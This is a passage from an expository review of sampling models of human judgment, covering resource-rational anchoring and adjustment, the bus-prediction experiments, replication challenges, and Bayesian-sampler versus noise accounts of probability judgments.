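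A simplified case shows why stopping early is worthwhile. Suppose an initial bias *b* shrinks to exactly *b* × *r*ᵗ after *t* steps. If each unit of bias adds a penalty of 1 and each step adds a penalty of *g*, the total penalty is *b* × *r*ᵗ + *gt*. The results for *b* = 3, *r* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.1 are as follows.

| Steps | Remaining bias | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
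| 4 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

The total is lowest where one more step would remove just as much bias as it costs. At that point,

$$\text{remaining bias} = \frac{g}{\ln(1/r)}$$

With these numbers, it is best to stop after about 8.5 steps, when the remaining bias is 0.45. Doubling the penalty for each step doubles the remaining bias to 0.90 and shortens the search to about 5.4 steps.

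In the formula, the remaining bias does not depend on the initial distance *b*. Someone who starts 6 units away instead of 3 should take about three more steps and finish with the same bias of 0.45. But in experiments the bias tends to grow with the anchor's distance from the correct answer. The model predicts this growth only if people set the number of steps in advance. If they always take 8.5 steps, about 15% of the initial distance remains, which is a bias of 0.45 from a distance of 3 and 0.90 from a distance of 6.

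The later version of the model assumes that people take the number of steps that works best on average for the problems they usually meet. This is partly reasonable, because someone who knew how far away the answer was would hardly need to search for it. But people might notice during the search that their estimate is still implausible and keep adjusting it, in which case the bias should grow more slowly with the distance between the anchor and the answer.

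### What the model reproduces

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman used the later version to simulate ten findings from earlier experiments. In most cases, they measured people's beliefs about each quantity in separate surveys. They then chose the step size and the penalty per step that best fitted the published results. Some anchors were self-generated, meaning that people thought of them unprompted, like the 365 days of an Earth year. The experimenter provided the others, usually by asking whether the quantity was larger or smaller than a given number.

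| Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap between a low and a high provided anchor that remains in the estimates | 48% | 53% |
| Share of the distance from a self-generated anchor to the correct value that people cover | 81% | 81% |
| The same share in another experiment, with no second task | 101% | 102% |
| The same share while also remembering eight letters | 72% | 83% |

The model also reproduces how the bias grows with distance. In one experiment, the experimenter added 400 to the last three digits of each business student's phone number. The students judged whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after the resulting year, then estimated the actual year. Students with higher numbers tended to give later estimates.

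Research has also found that anchors have more influence on people who are unsure of the answer and on people who know little about the topic. In the Mars example, suppose the belief has a standard deviation of 300 days instead of 100. The person now accepts the step from 405 down to 385 about 93% of the time, so the estimate rises by only 0.7 days per step instead of 4.6. After the same number of steps, the estimate is therefore closer to the anchor than it would be with a more certain belief.

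In 2005, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that paying people for accuracy or warning them about the bias made them adjust further from anchors they had come up with themselves, but not from anchors they were given. Time pressure reduced adjustment from self-generated anchors, whereas Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had found that it made no difference with provided ones. Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust only from self-generated anchors, and that provided anchors affect them in some other way.

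Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson gave a different explanation in 2010. People who receive an anchor often don't know whether the answer is above or below it. When they try harder, some adjust up and others down, so the average barely changes. When Simmons and colleagues told people the right direction instead of asking them for it, incentives increased adjustment from provided anchors. Incentives also had more effect when the anchor was implausibly extreme, which makes the right direction obvious.

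In the search model, this happens without people reasoning about direction. Surveys showed that people know more about the quantities in experiments with self-generated anchors, so their beliefs give the search more direction. In the simulation, incentives raised the number of steps from five to nine. This increased adjustment from self-generated anchors from 66% to 78% of the distance, but adjustment from provided anchors stayed at 44%. By the same reasoning, losing a few steps to time pressure matters little if each step achieves little.

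This is better evidence than most of the other simulations, because the numbers of steps came from one set of questions and correctly predicted the result for another. The model was less constrained elsewhere. The fitted number of steps ranged from five to 1,000 across experiments, although these numbers are hard to compare because a few large steps can have the same effect as many small ones. To fit the memory-task results in the table, the later version needed the model's penalty for each step to be about 1,500 times as large with the task as without it. The 2012 version, with different assumptions about step size and belief, fitted results from the same study with a penalty less than twice as large. The data therefore give little information about the true size of the penalty. When Simmons and colleagues offered incentives in the study where they told some people the direction, anchoring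 fell by 8%, while the model predicted a 42% drop.

Some of the ten findings may also be unreliable. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, cite failed attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's results, including the effects of memory load and warnings. If the original results are wrong, the model's success in fitting them counts against it.

### Predicting when a bus will leave

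In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) set the costs of time and error themselves to test whether these costs affect anchoring as the model predicts. For the first of two experiments, they recruited 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded six who had misunderstood the instructions.

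Participants predicted when a commuter would leave by bus. In one scenario, the first bus left at 8:01 on average and the next at 8:21. Participants studied ten past departures and made five practice predictions. In each of the 20 trials that followed, they saw when the commuter had reached the stop and clicked on a timeline to predict the departure. They then learned the actual time.

Each participant completed four scenarios, one for each combination of time cost and error cost. Participants could earn up to 100 points per trial, and 100 points were worth one cent. They lost either 0 or 30 points per second and either 0 or 10 points per unit of error. There was no deadline, but at 30 points per second, participants had no points left to lose after 3.3 seconds.

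The researchers did not supply an anchor. In every other trial, the commuter arrived early and the bus was on time, which was meant to give participants a low number to start from in the next trial. To measure adjustment, Lieder and colleagues fitted a straight line to the predictions:

$$\text{prediction} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{actual delay}$$

If people start from an anchor and cover a fixed share of the distance to the correct value, β is that share, or the relative adjustment. The anchor is then α/(1 − β), the delay at which the line shows no bias. Participants overestimated delays under three minutes and underestimated those over seven. The fitted anchor was about 7.5 minutes, and the relative adjustment was 41%.

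As predicted, a penalty for time cut the relative adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and a penalty for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%.

In the second experiment, Lieder and colleagues supplied the anchors. They recruited 60 people and excluded 17, one for incomplete data and 16 for misunderstanding the task. Before each prediction, the remaining 43 judged whether the commuter would depart before or after a given time, which was three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. Participants earned 10 points for a correct judgment and lost 100 for a wrong one, and they were right 75% of the time. When time was penalized, they had three seconds for this question before the penalty began.

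Participants predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 minutes after a low one. The costs again changed the relative adjustment in the predicted direction.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | Relative adjustment, no anchor supplied | Relative adjustment, anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
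| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

With supplied anchors, charging for time cut the relative adjustment from 37.2% to 28.2%. Charging for errors raised it from 31.2% to 34.2% according to the paper's text, but averaging the figures in its table gives a rise from 27.3% to 38.2%. The text and another table also disagree about which test statistic belongs to which cost, though both effects are statistically significant either way.

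### What else could flatten the line?

A slope below 100% does not by itself show anchoring, because the researchers drew each actual departure at random from those possible after the commuter's arrival, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be 0 or 10 minutes when the commuter arrives early, and 10 or 20 minutes when the commuter arrives late. The best predictions are 5 and 15 minutes, which are 5 minutes too high when the actual delay is 0 and 5 minutes too low when it is 20. The fitted line has a slope of 50% and an apparent anchor at 10 minutes, although the forecaster has no anchor.

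So the 57.8% adjustment without a supplied anchor, when errors were heavily penalized and taking time carried no penalty, may have been close to the best possible. This does not explain why the slope changed with the penalties, since the ideal forecast was the same in all conditions. But hurried people may take in the arrival time less precisely, and then they should rely more on the average delay. This would also flatten the line. It is a form of limited computation, but it involves no search from an anchor.

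Careless clicking could also have lowered the slope. If people click anywhere on a share λ of trials, the slope falls to 1 − λ times its previous value, so careless clicks on about 39% of trials would reduce it from 50.7% to 31.0%. Participants had good reason to click carelessly when only time was penalized, because the quickest click earned the most points wherever it landed. The search model implies no adjustment in that condition, since errors were not penalized, yet the measured adjustment was about 20% to 25%. Perhaps participants wanted to be right anyway, or saw part of the answer before they had time to click.

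The spread of the predictions could help distinguish these explanations. Clicking at random scatters predictions across the timeline, while a search that stops early keeps them close to its starting point. Relying on the average also keeps predictions close together, so telling it apart from anchoring requires a supplied anchor. Lieder and colleagues report that formal comparisons with other models, including Epley and Gilovich's, strongly favoured their model.

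In the second experiment, predictions depended somewhat on the supplied number, which neither careless clicking nor reliance on the average would explain. But the effect was much smaller than expected from the model. With buses 20 minutes apart, as in the example timetable, the anchors were 3 and 23 minutes. If people had started there and covered only 30% of the distance, their average predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes. The actual difference was 2 minutes, which would mean they covered about 90%. The anchors estimated from the fitted lines were also far from 3 and 23 minutes, at 9.7 and 12.7.

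Most of the flattening therefore came from something other than the supplied numbers. Participants may have started from their own anchor and used the supplied number only a little, or they may have relied on the average delay. A more direct test would be to check whether the 2-minute difference grows when time costs are high and shrinks when error costs are high. Lieder and colleagues compared slopes instead, so their results show that costs affect how closely people's estimates track the actual departures. They don't show whether costs affect how much a supplied anchor influences those estimates.

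### Deadlines and anchoring

Röseler and colleagues tested the effect of time on anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. All four used provided anchors and time limits, with no reward for accuracy, and none found stronger anchoring under time pressure.

In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers after seeing anchors that were half or twice the true length. The test used only the first six rivers. One group had about two minutes in total and the other had no time limit. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 kilometres in the hurried group and 1,507 kilometres in the other, a difference well within chance. But most of the hurried group finished only 12 to 17 rivers in about 124 seconds, while almost everyone in the other group finished all 30 in about 266 seconds. Both groups therefore spent roughly nine seconds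 on each river, so the time limit may have reduced the number of rivers people finished more than it reduced their thinking about each one.

In another study, 290 people estimated distances between European cities by clicking on a line, with a limit of 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question. The limit did not affect how far they moved from the anchor. However, they could click only in the last two seconds whatever the limit, which may have made every condition feel rushed. In a third study, people chose between two answers for how many times the letter "b" appeared in a grid of letters. The anchor had no effect on their choices, so there was no bias for time pressure to increase.

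The remaining study is the closest to an ordinary test, because it used questions from a standard anchoring experiment and set a time limit for each. It found anchoring but no effect of time. These results count against the idea that less time always means more anchoring. They count less against the model of Lieder and colleagues, which predicts little effect when people know almost nothing about the answer. But if a null result with provided anchors always fits the model, experiments of this kind can't test it. A better test would use questions on which people have fairly precise beliefs, give them a distant anchor and pay them for accuracy.

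Röseler and colleagues also doubt that the bus experiments measured anchoring, because the task differs so much from the usual anchoring tasks. They recommend discarding the current version of the insufficient-adjustment account but still consider adjustment models the most promising direction for research.

### Other explanations of anchoring

According to Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility theory, the comparison question changes what people remember. Someone who considers whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres looks for reasons why it might be about that long. Those reasons are still fresh when the person makes an estimate, so the estimate is too high. This could work alongside a search, in which people look for a number that fits the facts they remember. But later researchers failed to replicate a key result, and Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

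Another theory is that anchors change how people use the scale rather than what they believe. After people think about a small number, a large number seems even larger, so they choose a lower number to express the same impression. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes instead that people avoid estimates that feel too extreme, and that an anchor makes values far from it feel more extreme. Neither theory depends on people stopping a search early, so more time would not necessarily reduce the bias.

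People may also treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres probably considers that length plausible. If a person would have guessed 3,000 kilometres but gives the hint a quarter of the weight, the estimate becomes 3,500 and should stay there however long the person thinks. Taking the hint can improve accuracy. Attila was defeated in 451, but in one survey people who received no anchor guessed about 950 on average, so most of the anchors in that experiment were closer to the truth than people's own estimates.

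It is harder to argue that participants take a number from a wheel of fortune as a hint, although they might still assume that the experimenter would not ask about it if the answer were obvious. Hints could also explain part of the bus results. Lieder and colleagues suggest them as one reason people adjusted less when the researchers supplied an anchor.

*Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from precise numbers than from rounded ones. The proposed reason is that a precise number makes people think in finer units, so they adjust in smaller steps. This fits the search model, in which the same number of smaller steps leaves the estimate closer to the anchor. But the finding also fits the idea that people treat the anchor as a hint, since a person who asks about 4,985 kilometres seems to know more than one who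 asks about 5,000.

### When estimates move away from the anchor

Sometimes an anchor pushes estimates away from it. As Castillo and colleagues describe, Spicer, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn found in 2022 that people's estimates moved towards a comparison value if it was far from the true value, but away from it if it was close. This happened whether people judged what they saw or relied on knowledge. In the city-distance study by Röseler and colleagues, estimates fell by about 56 kilometres for every 100-kilometre increase in the anchor.

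Castillo and colleagues' model can explain this because the samples determine when the search stops. A search with a preset number of steps can't easily explain it, because the average estimate stays between the anchor and the centre of the person's belief. Symmetrical random errors can't explain it either. Suppose someone judges whether a picture contains more or fewer than 25 dots, then estimates the number. In the model, the search starts at 25 and continues until the samples on one side of 25 outnumber those on the other by enough. The person then gives the last sample as the estimate.

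If the person believes there are about 27 dots and the comparison value is 25, early samples fall on both sides of 25. The search tends to end only once it has moved clearly to one side, so the estimate is further from 25 than it would otherwise be. If the comparison value is 60, almost every sample is below it. The person quickly decides there are fewer than 60 dots and stops searching before reaching 27, so the estimate is too high.

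One rule therefore produces both effects, and it implies that the question people answer beforehand matters, because that question determines when the search stops. But in the studies by Spicer and by Röseler, participants saw the anchor on a visual scale, and no one had reported the effect in experiments where people type a number. Röseler and colleagues compared the two formats in a further study, but the results were inconclusive, so the effect may depend partly on seeing the anchor marked on the scale.

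### Differences across the lifespan

Rasmus Bruckner, Matthew Nassar, Shu-Chen Li and Ben Eppinger used a similar search to explain why children and older adults show more anchoring than younger adults. In their task, which Castillo and colleagues describe, a helicopter hidden by clouds drops bags of rewards, and participants place a bucket where they expect the next bag to land. The bags scatter around the helicopter's position. The helicopter occasionally moves, so when a bag lands far away, either the drop was unusual or the helicopter may have moved.

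In tasks like this, people are drawn towards irrelevant cues and often repeat their previous answer exactly despite new information, a bias psychologists call perseveration. Both biases are stronger in children and older adults.

In Bruckner and colleagues' model, a person draws samples by the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in small batches. After each batch, the person checks whether the average of the samples predicts the latest drop noticeably better than the existing estimate. If so, the person adopts the new average and draws another batch; otherwise, the person stops and keeps the existing estimate. A small batch may move too little to make a noticeable difference, in which case the person stops at once and repeats the old answer. Larger batches weaken both biases, and Bruckner and colleagues explain the age differences by assuming that people with more cognitive resources draw larger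 batches.

Noise added to each response doesn't easily explain exact repetition, since it would make consecutive answers differ. However, a reluctance to move the bucket would explain the repetition as well as sampling does. The researchers also infer batch size from the same behaviour they want to explain. The sampling explanation would be more convincing if independent measures of memory or processing speed predicted each person's batch size.

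## Probability judgments from a handful of samples

In the search model of anchoring, a person reports one mental sample as the answer, but judging a probability takes several samples and a way to count them. To judge the chance of rain tomorrow, someone might recall or imagine five similar days. If it rained on three of them, the obvious answer is 60%.

Raw counts like this are right on average, but with few samples, individual estimates are often extreme. A single sample can only give 0% or 100%. If an event has a probability of 10%, five independent samples will include no instance of it 59% of the time, and the person would conclude that it can't happen. Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be almost certain of landing within two percentage points of the truth.

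### Adding imaginary cases

People don't usually treat a run of failures as proof of impossibility. Someone who has played the lottery every week and always lost still thinks that winning is possible. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people combine the count with a general expectation about probabilities, which they hold before drawing any samples. If *k* of *N* samples are favourable, the judgment is

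$$\text{judgment} = \frac{k+b}{N+2b}$$

This amounts to adding *b* imaginary cases in favour of the event and *b* against it, where *b* is the strength of the prior expectation. When *b* is 1, the person initially treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With smaller values, the person expects more probabilities near 0% or 100%, and when *b* is 0 the formula gives the raw proportion. With *b* = 1, one favourable sample out of one gives 67% instead of 100%, and five out of five give 86%.

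If the event's probability in the person's mind is *p*, the average judgment is (*Np* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*). Unless *p* is 50%, this average is closer to 50% than *p* is, so the model produces conservatism. The table shows the size of the effect when *b* = 1. Its last two columns give the typical error (the root mean square, in percentage points) if all probabilities are equally common.

| Samples | Average judgment of a 2% event | Average judgment of a 98% event | Typical error of the raw count | Typical error with imaginary cases |
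|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 66% | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 6% | 94% | 9.1 | 8.7 |

The adjustment makes the average judgment of any given rare event too high, but it brings judgments closer to the truth across all events, so Zhu and colleagues think it is misleading to call conservatism a bias. But the benefit depends on how well the prior matches the events being judged. For a 2% event judged from five samples, the adjustment increases the typical error from 6 to 14 percentage points, so a person who mostly judges rare events would do better with raw counts.

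To estimate a realistic prior, Zhu and colleagues used data on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in a large collection of British English and what probabilities people take them to mean. The best fit was *b* = 0.27, which means that people talk about near-certain and near-impossible things more often than even chances.

### Accuracy at the expense of consistency

At a village fair, people throw balls at a coconut to knock it off a stick. Suppose someone recalls a single throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off. Raw counts give a probability of 100% for a hit, 100% for a hit that knocks the coconut off and 0% for a hit that leaves it in place. These answers are extreme but consistent, since the last two add up to the first. With *b* = 1, the three judgments are 67%, 67% and 33%. The probabilities of the two kinds of hit now add up to 100%, although the person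 gives only a 67% chance of any hit.

Inconsistent judgments can cost money. If the person bets at these odds, a bookmaker can sell them a 67-cent ticket that pays €1 for a hit that knocks the coconut off, and a 33-cent ticket that pays €1 for a hit that doesn't. The bookmaker then buys a ticket from them for 67 cents that pays €1 for any hit. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 33 cents.

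Zhu and colleagues reply that people who draw new samples for each question will rarely give consistent answers, even if they use raw counts. Raw counts are at least consistent on average, a property the Bayesian sampler gives up to make smaller errors.

### How a conjunction can seem more likely than its parts

In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked people to rank statements about her by probability. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller".

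Suppose a single event has a probability of 10% and a conjunction that includes it has a probability of 8%. If a person judges both from five samples with *b* = 1, the average judgments are 21% for the single event and 20% for the conjunction, which is the right order, but individual answers vary. If the person draws new samples for each question, the conjunction gets the higher judgment 22% of the time, the single event does 29% of the time, and the rest are ties.

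Now suppose that the person draws only two samples for the conjunction:

$$\text{single event: } \frac{5\times0.10+1}{5+2}=0.21 \qquad \text{conjunction: } \frac{2\times0.08+1}{2+2}=0.29$$

The conjunction now seems more likely than the single event on average, and the person rates it higher 65% of the time. With fewer samples, the imaginary cases carry more weight and pull the answer further towards 50%. If no sample is favourable, for example, the person gives the conjunction 25% and the single event 14%. The order can also stay correct, as when the single event has a probability of 30% and its average judgment is 36%, above the conjunction's 29%. This fits the finding that people commit the fallacy with some conjunctions but rarely with others.

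The reversal in the averages depends on people drawing fewer samples for conjunctions. Zhu and colleagues argue that a person has to check two things about each sample instead of one, and so may draw fewer in the same time. They also cite evidence that people's judgments of conjunctions vary more than their judgments of single events. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because extra errors in judging conjunctions would also make the answers vary more. In the example above, the two judgments would vary by almost exactly the same amount despite the different numbers of samples. Nobody has counted the samples directly, and in the model the number for conjunctions is a free parameter that researchers choose to fit the judgments.

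In the example, drawing four samples for the conjunction instead of five is enough to reverse the averages, but only just (22.0% against 21.4%). To produce the rates of over 80% seen in the Linda problem, the model has to use something closer to a single sample, which would give the conjunction the higher judgment 93% of the time.

The result also depends on using the same prior for both kinds of question, which is hard to defend as ideal reasoning. Two events have four possible outcomes: both happen, only the first happens, only the second happens, or neither happens. Someone who adds one imaginary case for and one against each single event should, to be consistent, add half a case to each of the four outcomes. The conjunction would then get half a case in favour and one and a half against, and its average estimated probability from two samples would be 17%, below the single event's 21%.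 Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent prior would remove the fallacy if people drew equal numbers of samples for both questions. They suggest that people use one adjustment for everything because it is often unclear whether an event is single or compound. For example, a coconut that falls but breaks on landing may or may not count as a success.

Sampling also doesn't easily explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy more often when they choose which statement is more likely than when they give numbers. When choosing, they could easily use the same samples for both statements, and the conjunction would then never seem more likely, because every sample that contains both events also contains each one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may remember only a summary of their samples and so have to draw new ones, and that they may draw more when they have to give a precise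 number.

### Misread samples as the rival explanation

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offered a simpler explanation, which they call probability theory plus noise. In their model, people estimate a probability from the raw count of remembered cases but sometimes misread a case. With probability *d*, they count a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. They count a case as rainy either because it was rainy and they read it correctly, or because it was dry and they misread it, so the average judgment is

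$$(1-d)\,p + d\,(1-p) = (1-2d)\,p + d$$

If *d*, the chance of misreading a sample, is 10%, a 2% event gets an average judgment of 11.6% and a 98% event gets 88.4%. This pull toward 50% is conservatism again, here caused entirely by computational noise. When rain is rare, there are more dry days to misread as rainy than rainy days to misread as dry, so the errors don't cancel.

The two models have the same averages for single events when

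$$d = \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

With *b* = 1 and five samples, for instance, *d* is 1/7, and both models give a 10% event an average judgment of 21%. However many events they ask about, researchers can't tell from the average judgments whether people misread samples or add imaginary cases. They can't rule out lapses of attention either, because lapses on a share λ of occasions give the same averages when λ = 2*d*. They can look instead at how much the answers vary, which a later section covers, or at other kinds of judgment.

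If *d* is the same for every question, misreading can't make the average judgment for a conjunction exceed that for the single event, but it can reverse up to half of individual answers. Costello and Watts argue that this is enough to explain the observed reversals, because experiments that rule out misunderstandings of "and" or "probability" usually find rates between 10% and 50%. In later work they allowed more misreading for conjunctions, which pulls those judgments further towards 50% and can reverse the averages. Drawing fewer samples for conjunctions has the same effect in the Bayesian sampler, and the two models again predict the same averages. The assumption of more misreading needs independent evidence as much as the assumption of fewer samples does.

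### Sums that should cancel

Costello and Watts tested their model by combining judgments so that the errors should cancel. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). If *d* is the same for every question, the judgments on each side contain two *d*s, so the difference between the sides should average zero even if each judgment is biased. Other combinations leave one or two *d*s over. For example, the judged probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B", minus that of A, should average *d*.

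In the first experiment, 83 people judged probabilities for 12 pairs of Irish weather events, with questions such as "cloudy", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". The second experiment, with results from 66 people, used nine pairs and added questions such as "cold and not windy".

| Combination of judgments | Predicted average | Observed average (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | 0.7 in the first experiment, −3.9 in the second |
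| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| Four sums with one *d* left over | *d* | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| Two sums with two *d*s left over | 2*d* | 48.7 and 52.7 |

People committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases in the first experiment and 46% in the second, so these near-zero sums come from judgments that contained many errors. However, the agreement with zero is less exact than suggested by the combined average of −0.01 that Costello and Watts emphasise for the two zero sums in the second experiment. One sum is about as far below zero as the other is above it, so they nearly cancel. If we treat all 594 values of each sum as independent, each average is more than three standard errors from zero. These deviations could arise if people misread conjunctions more often than other events, or drew fewer samples for them.

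The leftover sums imply a *d* of about 25%, so people would have to misread one remembered case in four. The Bayesian sampler gives the same result with only two samples if *b*, the strength of its prior, is 1. But Zhu and colleagues derived a *b* of 0.27 from everyday language. With that value, even a single sample gives a *d* of 18%, so the sampler needs a stronger prior than theirs to reach 25%.

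At least one rule of thumb can explain why the errors cancel, although Costello and Watts argue that none can because such rules don't follow probability theory. Suppose people judge "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with three quarters of the weight on the lower one, and judge "A or B" with three quarters on the higher one. If A is 30% and B is 60%, the answers are 37.5% and 52.5%. They add up to 90%, as A and B do, even though the first answer commits the conjunction fallacy. The other zero sum also cancels under this rule. For this pair, all four sums with one leftover equal 40, and both sums with two leftovers equal 80, so the rule reproduces the doubling too.

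Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and colleagues have proposed an averaging rule of this kind. Costello and Watts's better argument against it is that it predicts the conjunction fallacy for almost every pair of events unless random error hides it. More random error should then mean fewer fallacies. They found the opposite when they estimated each person's *d* from the leftover sums, as people with a higher *d* committed the fallacy more often (correlation .57). But four of the six sums add in the judgment of "A and B", so anyone who gives high judgments to conjunctions, for whatever reason, will tend to score high on both measures.

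### Two experiments on conditional probabilities

The models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that it is icy given that it is frosty. In Costello and Watts' later, extended account, a person counts the frosty days, counts how many of those were also icy, and divides the second count by the first, with misreadings in both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days, counts the icy ones and adds the usual imaginary cases.

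The difference shows up in another combination that should equal zero:

$$P(\text{icy}\mid\text{frosty})\,P(\text{frosty}) + P(\text{icy}\mid\text{not frosty})\,P(\text{not frosty}) - P(\text{icy})$$

If people misread some of their samples, their judged chances of ice on frosty and frost-free days, each weighted by the judged chance of such a day, still add up on average to their judged chance of ice overall. This is because every day they read as icy, they also read as either frosty or not frosty. The Bayesian sampler adjusts each judgment separately, so the weighted sum no longer matches the overall judgment. If 10% of days are frosty, and ice forms on 80% of frosty days and 2% of the others, then with *d* = 0.2 the sampler's average judgments make the sum about 7.5 percentage points too high. The sum should be too low for closely linked events that are common, and should match the overall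 judgment for unrelated events.

Zhu and colleagues tested four sums of this type. They asked 59 people about English weather, using a rare pair of closely linked events ("icy" and "frosty") and a common pair ("normal" and "typical"). Each person answered 20 questions about each pair, three times over. All four sums for the rare pair were reliably above zero, and three of the four for the common pair were reliably below zero, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. When the researchers fitted the models to each person's average answers, the Bayesian sampler fitted best for 40 people, the misreading model for 18 and the raw-count model for one.

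Near-synonyms are unusual material because people may hear "icy or frosty" as two names for the same thing. Leaving out all the "or" questions weakened the Bayesian sampler's advantage, but it was still the best-fitting model for 63% of people. The four sums contain no "or" questions, so this problem doesn't affect them.

In the other experiment, 84 people judged two pairs of more loosely linked events, "cold" and "rainy", and "windy" and "cloudy". None of the eight sums gave substantial evidence of a difference from zero. Misreading predicts sums of zero, but the Bayesian sampler predicts deviations too small to detect here. The sampler again fitted more people's average answers best, with 52 people against 32 for misreading. Zhu and colleagues ran this experiment first, and they left a third pair, "warm" and "snowy", out of the analysis because the two events are strongly linked. Results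 for that pair would have been useful, because strongly linked events are the ones that distinguish the models.

Fits to the individual answers gave less clear results. When the models were limited to at most 17 samples per person, the Bayesian sampler did better in both experiments. With higher limits, the models did about equally well in the first experiment, and the misreading model fitted more people in the second. People often round their answers to the nearest 5 or 10, which may have affected the comparison.

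These experiments are better evidence about how people judge conditional probabilities than about whether they misread samples. As Zhu and colleagues point out, someone could imagine only frosty days and then misread some of them. That version of the noise model would predict the same averages as the Bayesian sampler for every question in the two experiments. If that version is right, the misreadings would still improve accuracy, and there might have been little evolutionary pressure to remove them.

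### Where the search starts

Both models assume that samples come to mind in proportion to their probability, but sometimes the question itself makes certain cases easier to find. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many words in four pages of a novel had seven letters and ended in "ing", and how many had seven letters with "n" in the sixth place. People gave higher numbers for "ing" words because the ending is a better cue for finding examples, even though every such word also has "n" in the sixth place.

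How a question describes a category can have a similar effect. When people judge the parts of a category separately, their judgments usually add up to more than their judgment of the whole. Misreading and imaginary cases both explain this, because they raise the estimate for each part separately. With *d* at 10%, if "death from natural causes" is split into three causes, the separate judgments should add up to 20 percentage points more than the judgment of the whole. But judgments also change when people judge the whole category at once and the question names some examples. Neither model explains this on its own, since naming examples doesn't change the category.

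In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) attribute it to where the search begins. They assume that people move step by step from one possibility to the next by Markov chain Monte Carlo, as in the anchoring model, starting from any examples in the question. In their model, the judged probability is the share of samples that fall inside the category.

Suppose a category contains a likely explanation (45%) and an unlikely one (5%), and three explanations outside it share the other 50% equally. At each step, the person considers one of the other four explanations at random and accepts or rejects it by the same rule as in the anchoring model. The chance of leaving the category on the first step is 28% for someone who starts at the likely explanation and 75% for someone who starts at the unlikely one, because all the other explanations are more probable than the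 unlikely one. If the person counts the starting point and one further sample, the average judgment of the category's probability is 86% after the likely example and 63% after the unlikely one. If the question names no examples and the person starts at a random member of the category, chosen in proportion to its probability, the average is 84%. After many steps, all three averages approach the correct 50%.

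In the first of four online experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues, 59 people learned that a scene contained a certain object, such as a table, and had 20 seconds to judge the probability that it also contained an object whose name began with a certain letter. Some questions named typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C"), some named unusual ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe) and some named none. As the model predicts, typical examples raised the judgments and unusual ones lowered them.

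The second experiment, with 180 people, paired the same examples with different visible objects. A crosswalk is typical near a road but not near a sink, and the reverse is true of a coffee maker. Unusual examples again lowered the judgments, and which examples did so depended on the visible object. This time, typical examples did not reliably raise the judgments.

If the effects come from stopping the search early, they should grow when people have less time or attention. The third experiment cut the limit to five seconds and paid its 62 participants more for faster answers. Both effects appeared again. Typical examples raised judgments more on fast trials than on slow ones, but the lowering effect of unusual examples did not differ reliably. This comparison is weak evidence, because participants chose their own speed and may have answered some questions faster for reasons other than time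 pressure. In the fourth experiment, 69 people had to remember three digits while they answered. Compared with the first experiment, unusual examples lowered judgments more, but typical examples did not raise them reliably more.

The fitted number of samples fell from 230 in the first two experiments to 170 under time pressure and 110 with the memory task. But the fitted number of hidden objects in the imagined scene also fell, from six to three and two respectively, so the change in samples is hard to interpret by itself. These numbers are also much larger than a handful. Drawing 170 samples in five seconds requires at least 34 a second, while Vul and colleagues supposed that considering one possibility takes a few hundred milliseconds. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that many of the samples are repeats, so a person considers far fewer different possibilities.

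Attention might explain why the examples matter, but symmetrical misreading can't. Steven Sloman and colleagues, who found the lowering effect earlier, suggested that unusual examples distract people from the typical ones. The search model describes one way this could happen and predicts that the effect should fade with more time. The two sources of error are also compatible, and the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler, a later model by Zhu and colleagues, combines a prior with samples that depend on earlier ones.

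### The quantum sequential sampler

Some researchers think the samples come from a different kind of probability. Quantum models of judgment use the mathematics of quantum physics but don't assume that the brain is a quantum computer. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* describes these models as giving mental representations a different geometric structure, which naturally leads to some violations of ordinary probability theory.

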